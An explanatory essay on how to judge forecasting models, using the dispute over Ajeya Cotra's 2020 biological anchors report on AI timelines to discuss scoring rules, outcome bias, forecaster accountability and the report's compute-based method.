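# How to judge a forecasting model: accuracy in hindsight, soundness at the time, and contribution to the debate

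## The dispute and the three standards

A forecasting model is a set of explicit assumptions from which a forecaster calculates when an event will happen or how probable it is. People build such models for elections, epidemics, the climate and the arrival of advanced AI. Someone who asks whether a model was good may want to know whether its forecast came true, whether its method was defensible at the time, or whether it helped anyone else think. The answers can differ, and with AI they are also hard to get because most of the forecast events have not happened yet.

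On 20 December 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, published *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* on the forum LessWrong. He believed that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving, had held bad views about when powerful AI would come and how dangerous it would be, and had let those views control its funding. He invited people who knew better to correct him. His main evidence on timing was the 2020 *Draft report on AI timelines* by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation. It is usually called the biological anchors report, or Bio Anchors, because Cotra used quantities from biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. Her median date for such an AI was 2050.

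A reader asked whether long timelines reflected badly on the foundation, given that they had looked reasonable before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Yudkowsky answered that sponsoring and citing Cotra's work did. He pointed to his 2021 critique, which he described as "clearly correct in retrospect" about why the analysis was "obviously wrong at the time", two judgments that rest on different evidence.

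Another commenter then introduced a third standard, whether a model was "a productive step in the conversation", and thought this was a lower bar than turning out correct or even having a highly defensible method. The commenter asked whether Yudkowsky saw value in the later work of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Kokotajlo confirmed in the thread that he saw this work as building on Cotra's. The commenter also asked whether Yudkowsky's complaint was that Open Philanthropy had wrongly taken a useful model as its guide, or that making the model had been a bad idea from the start.

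Yudkowsky replied that the foundation had let the estimate guide it and had promoted it. He would probably not have objected if it had labelled the work as obviously wrong but perhaps worth building on. He also could not imagine how anyone could build anything sound on the work. If he is right about that, a model with a bad enough method cannot contribute anything, and Cotra's model fails even the commenter's lower standard.

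### The terms

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI with a stated level of ability will exist, usually given as probabilities by year. The median is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance. Someone with a median of 2050 may still put substantial probability on 2035 or on the next century. Medians vary widely, even among people who have studied the question closely. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, three people who had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the question gave their median number of years until AI could automate 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo gave 4 years, Cotra 13, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch 40.

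The choice of event matters as much as the year. Cotra forecast transformative AI (TAI), software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the industrial revolution. She defined that effect in terms of economic growth. World output grew by roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. A comparable effect today would be another tenfold acceleration, from 2–3% a year to 20–30%, assuming that people used the software wherever it was profitable. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as people can, but definitions differ, so a report of a forecast should give the forecaster's definition along with the date. Yudkowsky's post treats Cotra's 2050 as a median for AGI, but it was her median for TAI. A system might satisfy some of the looser definitions of AGI while falling far short of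 producing 20% growth.

Cotra's model is based on computation, measured in FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and a large training run takes so many that researchers count them in powers of ten. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, so forecasters also use effective compute, which is the training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra's main source for that gain was a 2020 measurement by Hernandez and Brown, who found that a 2019 image-recognition model needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than a 2012 model to reach the same performance. On that task, a 2019 training run with ten times the FLOP of the 2012 run would have had about 440 times its effective compute.

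### Three standards

*Accuracy in hindsight* is a comparison of the forecast with what happened. The judge checks whether the event occurred and how much probability the forecaster had put on its occurring when it did. This requires an outcome and a definition precise enough for people to agree on whether the outcome counts. If the forecast was a probability, the judge also needs a scoring rule, a formula that turns the probability and the outcome into a score. The full verdict has to wait for the event or the deadline. This severely limits how far Cotra's headline forecast can be judged, since in October 2026 the year 2050 is still more than two decades away. Some intermediate predictions can already be checked, such as how much developers would spend on training in a given year, but a forecaster can do well on these and badly on the final date, or the other way round.

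*Soundness at the time* means that the evidence and methods available to the forecaster supported the forecast, whatever the outcome. To apply this standard, a judge needs a record from the period of what data existed, what rival methods were available, and how openly the forecaster stated her doubts. The judge can reach a verdict on the day of publication or twenty years later, though by then it is hard to forget how things turned out.

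It is harder to decide what to compare the method with. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post, who had once worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, defended Bio Anchors as a bad way of predicting timelines but better than any other that people have tried. The commenter conceded that the argument was rather crazy in an absolute sense. Another participant asked whether it is a mistake to change one's mind a lot because of a crazy argument, even if it is the best one available.

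The objection has a simple form in terms of probability. Suppose someone produces an argument that AGI will come in year X. How far this should move a listener from year Y towards year X depends on the ratio

P(this argument appears, if AGI comes in X) / P(this argument appears, if AGI comes in Y).

Good arguments for X are more likely to turn up if X is true, so their ratio is well above one. Crazy arguments for X turn up whether or not X is true, so their ratio is close to one and they should hardly change the listener's odds. The defender answered that a person who starts out with almost no information can reasonably move a long way on a wild argument, provided that it has some connection to reality. That condition is essential, because an argument whose ratio is one leaves the odds unchanged even for someone who starts out ignorant. The two therefore disagreed about whether Cotra's biological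 quantities carried any information about the date. When pressed, the defender gave the model a "medium" probability of being a generally good framework, with many of its details likely to change.

He also said he was most worried about the assumption that, at any given time, the gap in performance between natural and man-made artefacts is about the same across domains. He would believe it more readily if someone specified which metrics count, compared more artefacts, and repeated the comparison for, say, 1950 and 2000. Judging soundness at the time requires this sort of evidence, which researchers could have gathered in 2020 and which doesn't depend on when TAI arrives.

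*Contribution to the debate* covers what other people learned, corrected or built because of the forecast. It is hard to show that the forecast was the cause. The evidence includes later models that keep parts of the old one, published corrections of a particular input, and testimony from people who changed their minds. Testimony is weak on its own, since people can be wrong about where their ideas came from, and in this thread another participant disputed Kokotajlo's account of how Cotra had influenced him. A judge also needs some idea of what these people would have done without the forecast. Others take a few years to respond, but the judge doesn't have to wait for the predicted event. A contribution can also be harmful, because a prominent report can fix people's attention on the wrong number.

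### One forecast, three ways to pass

An invented case shows how much our judgment of a forecasting model can depend on which standard we use. A school committee wants to know how many people will come to the summer fair so it can order food.

Suppose the caterer predicts 340 guests because that is his house number, and 338 come. His forecast was accurate, but his method was worthless and nobody learned anything from it.

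Suppose instead that the treasurer averages the attendance of the last five years, adjusts it for advance ticket sales, and forecasts 340 with a likely range of 300 to 380. On the morning of the event, a water main bursts, the police close the road, and 60 people get through. Her method was sound, but her forecast was badly wrong. Since the committee had always forecast attendance this way, she added nothing to what it knew.

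Or suppose that a parent multiplies the number of families by the number of people in each and by the share of families who will come. She uses 400 families, three people and 100%, and gets 1,200. She does not check last year's figure, which is in a folder on the table. Again 338 people come, so her forecast was wrong, and her method was careless too. But because she wrote out each part of the calculation, a teacher notices that 400 is the number of pupils, many of whom are siblings, and that nobody has ever asked how many families attend. He finds 280 families and a turnout of 40%, which gives 336, and the committee uses his method from then on.

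The word "lower" in the commenter's remark is therefore a little misleading, because the caterer and the treasurer met a higher standard without meeting the lowest one. A productive forecast may need less truth and rigour than the other standards require, but it needs other people to do something with it. The parent's sum also shows that a badly made forecast can lead to good work, which Yudkowsky doubted in Cotra's case, but it does not show that Bio Anchors did so. The parent's sum was sensible but used bad numbers, whereas Yudkowsky holds that Cotra's premises were false.

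### What the verdict is about

The parent's forecast can be judged on four things, which deserve different marks. The *structure* (families times people times turnout) was good. The *inputs* were bad, so the *headline*, 1,200, was wrong. The fourth is the *use* others made of the forecast. If the committee ordered 1,200 lunches without asking where the number came from, the committee is partly to blame.

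Bio Anchors estimates when developers will be able to afford the computation needed for TAI. The computation needed falls as algorithms improve, while the amount developers can afford rises. The inputs include how many FLOP TAI would have taken with 2020 methods and how fast that requirement falls. The headline forecast is a median of 2050. Its uses range from grant decisions to later forecasts.

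Much of the quarrel under Yudkowsky's post is between people applying different standards from this list. Kokotajlo had once called the report the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines, while arguing that Cotra's estimate of the computation required was much too high. He recalled replacing the values in her spreadsheet with ones he found more plausible and getting a median of around 2030, so he accepted the report's structure but not its headline forecast. Another commenter, who thought several of Cotra's inputs absurd, could find no mistake in the structure either. He compared it to the Drake equation, which multiplies a series of factors to estimate the number of civilisations in the Milky Way. Drake's original values implied between a thousand and a hundred million. Astronomers have found no reliable evidence of any, but it is hard to say what is wrong with the equation itself.

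Kokotajlo counted it as a strength of Cotra's model that it assumes so little. Someone who thinks the bottleneck is data rather than computation can enter that belief and still get an answer. His questioner in the thread saw the same flexibility as a defect. He argued that if the model can give 2030 or 2050 depending on what the user prefers, people should admit that they start with an intuition and choose parameters to fit it. Kokotajlo replied that, as far as he could tell, playing with the model had changed his own intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already think. Both have a point. Because the model's structure accepts almost any input, whether its headline forecast turns out right or wrong is weak evidence of how good that structure is. The structure is useful if people can estimate its inputs better than they can guess the date directly, and that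 has to be checked for each input.

### The work, its author and its sponsor

Judging a model is also separate from judging the person or institution behind it. Yudkowsky blamed Open Philanthropy more than Cotra because he thought people selected to hold an opinion bear less responsibility than those who select them. One commenter found even that too harsh, recalling that Cotra had not claimed high confidence, had noted in the report that advisers she respected expected TAI sooner, and had shortened her own timelines two years later. The commenter thought sponsoring such work would be a bad sign if the foundation had cited it as especially authoritative, but did not think it had.

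Settling that would require evidence from grants and internal decisions, which the spreadsheet doesn't provide. A funder can reasonably pay for a report that turns out to be flawed, or misuse a sound one. The defender of Bio Anchors agreed that, if one had to assign the foundation a single view around 2020, a median about 30 years away would be fair, but said that the foundation published its reports to advance the discussion, not to promote a belief.

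Cotra's 2020 report is a poor guide to what she thinks now. The 13 years she gave in the 2023 discussion point to 2036, but for a different event, so the gap between 2036 and 2050 does not measure how far her view had moved. In a later comment on her timelines, in *All of Ajeya Cotra's Comments + Replies*, she wrote that she now defers a good deal to engineers at METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, and at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

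## How much one outcome says about a forecast

Suppose that in 2020 two people forecast whether transformative AI would exist by 2036. Forecaster A gave it 18%, the biological anchors report's figure, and forecaster B gave it 50%. Neither ruled the event in or out, so both can claim to have allowed for whatever happens. To judge them by accuracy in hindsight, we need to measure how far each forecast was from the outcome and decide how much that distance should change our opinion of the forecaster.

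### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared distance between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)².

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast gets 0, one that was certain and wrong gets 1, and a forecast of 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. Some papers, such as *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), double the score, so it runs from 0 to 2.

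The main alternative is the logarithmic score:

Log score = ln(the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened).

Its best value is 0, and worse forecasts get larger negative numbers.

Both rules are *proper*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If she believes p but states q, her expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

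She can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if q equals p. If the score used plain distance instead of its square, someone who believed 60% would do best by claiming to be certain.

The Brier and log scores penalize confident mistakes very differently. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 1% chance, her Brier score is 0.98 and her log score is −4.6. If she had given it 0.01%, her Brier score would barely change, but her log score would fall to −9.2. At 0%, her log score is minus infinity, and no later success can make up for it.

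For A and B the possible scores are as follows.

| | Event happens by 2036 | Event does not happen by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| A's Brier score (18%) | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| B's Brier score (50%) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A's log score | −1.71 | −0.20 |
| B's log score | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Shift in the odds | 2.8 to 1 toward B | 1.6 to 1 toward A |

The last row shows how much the outcome should change a judge's mind about whether A or B has the better model. The judge should multiply their prior odds by the ratio of the probabilities that A and B gave to the outcome. This ratio is 0.50/0.18, or about 2.8, in B's favour if the event happens, and 0.82/0.50, or about 1.6, in A's favour if it doesn't. (The difference between the two log scores is the logarithm of this ratio.) A judge who started at even odds would end up 74% confident in B if the event happens and 62% confident in A if it doesn't. A judge who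 had read both models closely and favoured A by 5 to 1 would still favour A by 1.8 to 1 after the event happened.

A single outcome is much stronger evidence when the forecasters disagreed sharply about it. If A had said 1% and B 50%, the event would shift the odds toward B by 50 to 1, enough to overturn most prior opinions. Similarly, if a forecaster gives a narrow range for next year's spending on AI training and the true figure is ten times the top of the range, that one result shows that something in the model is wrong. Forecasters who spread their probability widely, as people who forecast AI timelines usually do, get less credit when they are right and are also hard to refute.

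### How many forecasts separate skill from luck

If one result is weak evidence, the obvious remedy is to collect more of them. Suppose that A always states the true probability p of an event and B is always off by d. On average, A's Brier score is better by d² per question. On any particular question luck can reverse this, and the standard deviation of the gap is 2d√(p(1 − p)). Over n independent questions, A's expected lead grows in proportion to n while the effect of luck grows only in proportion to √n. The expected lead reaches twice its standard deviation, a common threshold for ruling out chance, when

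n = 16p(1 − p)/d².

If the true probability is always 18% and B always says 50%, this takes about 23 questions. If B says 28%, it takes about 236. If the true probability is 50% and B is off by ten percentage points, it takes 400. In each case, that many questions gives A only about an even chance of clearing the threshold.

*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, compared a forecaster who knew the true probabilities with one whose forecasts contained random errors. In one comparison, the difference between them was statistically significant less than half the time, even with 100 questions. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, chose its "superforecasters" by their rank after a season of about nine months, which had more than 100 questions according to Atanasov and Himmelstein. A participant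 writes in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* that it takes on the order of 100 unique questions to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from people who made some lucky guesses.

Transformative AI will arrive at most once, so someone who forecasts AI timelines can't supply 100 resolved questions about its arrival. She can make many smaller predictions, about chip prices, training budgets or test scores, but these are far from independent, because if she underestimates how fast algorithms improve, she will probably be wrong in the same direction on many of them. When n results have an average pairwise correlation of r, they carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent results. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 questions are worth about two independent ones.

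A correct forecast is also weaker evidence of skill if the judge picks out the forecaster after the event rather than in advance. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, points out that a good scoring system favours the more accurate of two contestants, but questions whether the winner of a large tournament will be one of the most accurate. With enough contestants, some will do very well by luck. Thousands of people have published dates for AGI, so if it arrives in 2031, somebody will have predicted that year.

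Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a way to score forecasters before the outcome is known, by measuring how far each forecast is from the group's consensus. This can help when the consensus is usually about right, but it is less useful for AI timelines, where people often dispute whether the consensus is badly wrong.

### Outcome bias

People tend to draw much stronger conclusions from single outcomes than this arithmetic allows. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of risky decisions and their results, and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking behind each decision. The students had all the relevant information that the decision maker had, so the results should not have affected their ratings.

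In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that killed 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70. The successful decision got a higher rating in 44% of pairs and a lower one in 9%. Seven of the last eight students said, when asked, that the outcome should not count, but it affected their ratings too.

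Readers of a medical case might suspect that the doctor knew more than they were told. The third experiment avoided this by using gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. A man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also thought better of people who refused a gamble if it would have lost. In the fourth experiment, the bias also affected predictions of a physician's future competence, even though the researchers excluded ratings by students who thought the outcome was relevant to what they were rating.

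The fifth experiment most resembles judging a forecaster. In it, 111 students said whether they would let another student choose between two decks of cards on their behalf, with $20 for each of them if the card was red. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown composition. In one version, the other student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has few red cards, but not after a red one. So a student who switched after losing the first draw had reasoned better than one who switched after winning it. Yet after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the other student choose and one became less willing, while after two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

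The original samples were small, but the main effect has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most participants thought that the outcome *should* count, which fits less well with the original findings, and only 44 said that it shouldn't. Those 44 also showed the bias, but the majority may have been applying a principle they were willing to defend rather than making a mistake.

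Judging a decision by its outcome is often defensible. Baron and Hershey argue that outcomes are legitimate evidence when the judge can't see what the decision maker knew. If all we know is that a space shuttle exploded, it is reasonable to suspect that someone made a bad decision, and we don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. The case for using outcomes is stronger if decision makers have a motive to mislead people about what they knew. The bias lies in continuing to rely on the outcome when the decision maker's reasoning is known. Researchers disagreed about how far studies had demonstrated such a bias. Hershey and Baron criticised some of the research on this ground in 1992, and Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that people's use of outcomes is worth studying whether or not it is a mistake.

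This distinction matters for AI timelines because some forecasters disclose more of their reasoning than others. If a chief executive predicts AGI by 2030 and gives no argument, people will have to judge the forecast mostly by whether it comes true. Cotra published her assumptions and a spreadsheet, so a critic can examine them and has less need to infer their quality from when AGI arrives.

But even a fully disclosed timeline model differs from the bypass operation. The students knew that the risk of death was 8%, so they learned nothing about the risk from one death. Nobody knows the true probability of transformative AI by 2036, and a model's premises may be false in ways that no reader can yet see. Judging the model is more like drawing from the mystery deck, where each card is evidence of the deck's composition. If transformative AI arrives by 2036, it is therefore reasonable to think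 somewhat less of A's model. It would be outcome bias to think far less of it after a 2.8 to 1 shift in the odds, or to conclude that A must have been careless.

A related error is to overestimate, once you know an outcome, how likely it seemed beforehand. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 study in which Baruch Fischhoff told some people how a situation had turned out and asked what probability people who didn't know would have given that result. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities the uninformed people actually gave. So a critic who calls a forecast obviously wrong is more convincing if he objected in writing before the outcome, as Yudkowsky did in 2021, though an early objection can still be wrong.

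### Murphy's three kinds of goodness

Meteorologists have thought about this longer than most because they make forecasts every day. Allan Murphy, a pioneer of forecast verification, argued in *What is a good forecast?* (1993) that forecasters and users disagree about which forecasts are good partly because they mean different things by "good". He distinguished three kinds of goodness.

*Consistency* is the match between a forecast and what the forecaster really thinks. A forecast is inconsistent if, for example, the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 30% but announces 60% because people blame her more for unexpected rain than for unexpected dry weather. Proper scoring rules encourage consistency, but prizes for the top few places can undermine it, because a contestant who is far behind may do best by exaggerating and hoping to be lucky.

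*Quality* is how closely a forecast matches what happened. *Value* is the benefit people get from using the forecast to make decisions, and a higher-quality forecast doesn't always have more of it. Suppose a funder will pay for safety research if the chance of transformative AI by 2036 is above 10%. It will pay whether it believes A's 18% or B's 50%, so the two forecasts are equally valuable for this decision, even though one will get a much better score.

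Murphy's scheme fully covers only one of the three standards for judging a forecasting model, accuracy in hindsight, which he calls quality. His second criterion is consistency, which the World Meteorological Organization's WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research describes as agreement with the forecaster's best judgment, given what she knows. This is much weaker than soundness at the time, because a forecaster's best judgment can still be foolish. The caterer who sincerely expected 340 guests because that was his house number was consistent. Value overlaps with contribution to the debate, but it concerns people who act on a forecast, not forecasters who learn from it.

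Leaving out soundness probably does little harm in weather forecasting, because a bad method for predicting rain produces bad scores within a season. But a bad method for forecasting 2050 can go undetected for thirty years unless someone examines it directly.

### The case against leniency

One failed prediction is weak evidence against a forecaster, and people overreact to it, but forecasters can use this to excuse any failure. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how experts make such excuses. For a project reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked experts to rate the likelihood of each of three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The project ran for almost 20 years, long enough for him to see which outcomes occurred.

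Tetlock also had experts say beforehand how likely various outcomes would be if their own view of a situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was. Their answers gave a ratio like the one for A and B, which determined how far they should change their minds after the outcome. When the outcome favoured the rival view, they generally changed their minds much less than their own answers implied they should. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, lists some of their defences in its summary of the book: the prediction was only off on timing, it nearly came true, or they had bad luck.

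Any of these explanations may be correct. Someone who expected Quebec to vote to leave Canada in 1995 could point out that the separatists lost by about one percentage point, which makes the forecast look better than a landslide would have. But people use these explanations selectively, which shows that they serve as excuses. After a success, Tetlock's experts rarely said that they had almost been wrong or had got lucky.

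Two of the excuses are especially weak for AI timelines. A forecaster who says "only the timing was off" concedes nearly everything, because timing is what a timeline forecasts. A miss of one year deserves more credit than a miss of thirty, but the fair way to give it is to score the forecaster's probabilities for several dates, chosen in advance. As for bad luck, the calculation already allows for it. Events with a probability of 18% happen almost one time in five, which is why the shift against A is only 2.8 to 1. If she asks the judge to ignore that shift as well, she is counting her bad luck twice.

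Whether to reward people for good reasoning or for good results is partly an empirical question, and Tetlock and others have tested it. Psychologists had often warned that holding people accountable for results makes their judgment worse. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand participants in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their process, their outcomes, both, or neither. The outcome group forecast more accurately than the process group, and the gap grew over time. The process group was better at sharing what it knew, which made the people who read its explanations more accurate. Participants who answered for both forecast more accurately than the process group and shared their knowledge better than the outcome group.

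This is good evidence for judging forecasters by their results, at least where the results arrive within months and people can learn from them. The outcome of a forecast for 2050 will come too late to learn from. The nearest substitute is to have the same model predict things that will be known within a year or two, and to agree in advance how much a miss should count against it.

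## The biological anchors report of 2020

By 2020 nobody had built transformative AI or anything close to it, so forecasters had no past cases to extrapolate from. Cotra instead guessed how much computation it would take to train such a system, then extrapolated quantities that people could already measure. Her draft ran to more than 200 pages with its appendices, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, but its central calculation is short.

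Cotra started by estimating how many FLOP it would have taken to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. Better algorithms lower this number every year, while cheaper computers and bigger budgets raise the number that someone can afford for one training run. The forecast date is the year when the two numbers meet. Because her estimate of the FLOP required could be off by a factor of billions, she gave it as a probability distribution, so the model's output is a probability for every year.

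### The computation needed

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates the first number using six "anchors", each a number of FLOP derived from a fact about living things.

Three of them start from the human brain. Cotra put the brain's computation at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times as much. The computation needed to train it is then

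training FLOP = F × H × N.

F is the FLOP that the model performs per second of experience, about 10¹⁶. H is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether the model did well. The result is immediate for a language model that predicts the next word, but might take months for a model that is learning to run a company. N is the number of such attempts the model needs. Cotra estimated N from the model's roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and from how much more data existing models need as they grow. With a horizon of nine hours, or 32,000 seconds, N is roughly 10¹⁴, and multiplying the three gives about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

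The horizon was her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, so she split the range into short, medium and long. The argument for a long horizon is that evolution selected people partly for their ability to learn new skills over months or years, and a model may need similar training to gain it. But researchers might avoid this by training a model to imitate experts, having people rate its immediate behaviour, or breaking long tasks into short steps. Skills a model learns over minutes might also carry over to tasks that take days.

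For the *genome* anchor, one of the other three, Cotra kept the brain-like speed and the long horizon but assumed only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. For the *lifetime* anchor, she multiplied the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by the billion seconds it takes to reach age 32. She then multiplied the result by about 1,000, partly because AI models need far more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading.

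The *evolution* anchor is the total computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, that the average animal's brain did 10⁴ FLOP per second, about as much as a nematode worm's, and that this continued for 10¹⁶ seconds. Multiplying these gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, with an allowance for inefficiency | 10²⁸ | 5% |
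| Short horizon | Brain-like model, feedback after about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like model with few parameters, feedback after years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like model, feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like model, feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
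| None of these | Even the evolution anchor is too low | – | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgments, and she said that other people's intuitions might reasonably differ. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5% because it implied that companies could already afford to build a transformative model. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP and around $1 million to train. If so little computation were enough, she argued, some company would already have built a transformative model. She therefore ruled out values below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of values between 10²³ and 10²⁷, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸.

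She also checked the framework against existing models. The framework implied that the models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which she thought was not obviously wrong. This is a loose test, since it is hard to compare a language model with a bee.

David Roodman, an economist who reviewed a draft in April 2020, mainly criticised Cotra's "ecumenical" approach of mixing the anchors together. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* discusses one alternative, which is to treat two estimates as measurements of the same quantity and average them, giving more weight to the more precise one. Suppose one anchor points to 10³¹ FLOP and another to 10³⁸, each with a standard deviation of three powers of ten. Combining them as measurements gives about 10³⁴·⁵, with a standard deviation of 2.1 powers of ten. Cotra's mixture has the same centre but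 a standard deviation of 4.6, so very early and very late dates both stay likely.

Mixing seems the better choice when anchors contradict each other. If a model needs feedback every 32 seconds, it doesn't need to wait a year for it, and a compromise between the two is no more likely to be right than either. But mixing requires weights, and Cotra had little besides judgment to base them on.

### From a requirement to a date

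The rest of the model turns this distribution into dates. One participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* recalled that Cotra predicted training runs costing $1 billion by 2025. She tied the money available in the long run to 1% of GDP. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, algorithms stop improving in her model after about 45 years and computation stops getting cheaper after about 50, so from then on only economic growth increases the affordable amount of computation.

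Without the limits, the arithmetic fits on one line. If training a transformative model takes R FLOP with 2020 methods, if developers can afford A FLOP in 2020, if the affordable amount grows by a factor g each year and if better algorithms cut the requirement by a factor a each year, the two meet after

t = log(R/A) / (log g + log a) years.

The table below sets two of these to invented round numbers, 10²⁴ FLOP for A and 2 for g. Its dates are therefore not Cotra's, but they show how sensitive such a model is to its inputs.

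| Anchor | a = 1.3 | a = 1.7 | a = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon (10³¹) | 2037 | 2033 | 2032 |
| Medium horizon (3 × 10³⁴) | 2045 | 2040 | 2038 |
| Long horizon (10³⁸) | 2054 | 2046 | 2044 |

Cotra's best guess was an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists this alongside the conservative and aggressive versions she also published. The conservative version gave 2% by 2036 and 60% by 2100, with a median of 2090. The aggressive version gave 45% by 2036 and 90% by 2100.

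People have quoted slightly different figures for the report's best guess. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) gave 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The report was a draft, and the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, warned readers that the numbers were still changing. Cotra said in her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that she had so far focused mostly on the high-level structure.

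Cotra's 80% probability of transformative AI by 2100 depends heavily on the weights. She assumed that if even the evolution anchor was too low, nobody would develop transformative AI this century, which takes away ten percentage points. The evolution anchor itself reaches only about 50% by 2100, so its 10% weight takes away another five. So 15 of the 20 points she left for "not by 2100" come from the two rows of her table that require the most computation, both of which she had investigated only briefly.

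Strictly speaking, these are probabilities that someone can afford the computation by a given year. Researchers might take longer to use it, or they might succeed with a cheaper method.

### What she could have known about algorithms

Cotra herself pointed out that algorithmic progress was the model's weakest input. She wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any of the other three main components, and that she had done "very little research" into its trends. Alexander quotes the passage at length in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post about how the report had aged.

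Cotra's main source was the paper by Hernandez and Brown. They found that the FLOP needed for a fixed level of image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. They also reported that the time the best commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. The only other systematic study she knew of was Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). Cotra didn't examine it in detail, but relied on the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who knew the results and thought they fitted halving times of 13 to 36 months.

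Cotra then assumed a halving time of between 2 and 3.5 years.

| Evidence or assumption | Halving time | Improvement per year | Improvement in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7 times | 180 times |
| Optimisation software, 1996–2017 | 13 months | 1.9 times | 600 times |
| Grace's six domains, as Christiano read them | 13–36 months | 1.3–1.9 times | 10–600 times |
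| Cotra's assumption | 2–3.5 years | 1.2–1.4 times | 7–32 times |

She gave two reasons for assuming slower progress than her sources had measured. First, the sources covered narrow problems with clear benchmarks, which many researchers could work on directly. Nobody had yet trained a transformative model, so improvements would have to come through work on proxies, such as an image classifier whose better design could also be used in one. Second, a transformative model might need several partly independent abilities, such as vision, language and motor control, and researchers might have to make progress on all of them to halve the total compute needed for training. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in the size of the adjustment and that some readers would prefer to adjust the other way.

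Both reasons are sensible, but the evidence available in 2020 also gave reasons to adjust the other way. Hernandez and Brown had found faster improvement for some systems based on the Transformer, the design behind GPT-3, and for some that learn by trial and error. These seem more similar to a transformative model than an image classifier does. Their main series also measured how much less computation researchers needed to match the performance of a 2012 model. That is weaker evidence of how much better methods help at the frontier, where there may be more left to improve. Alexander says later research found that the apparent speed of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Cotra couldn't have known that result, but she could have asked whether the speed of progress depends on how hard the task is.

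*The Colliding Exponentials of AI* took the faster trend at face value. It calculated that a 16-month halving time would make AI about 160 times more efficient by the end of the decade, and considered 100 to 1,000 times reasonable. In a note added later, the author reports feeling "less confident and bullish about algorithmic progress".

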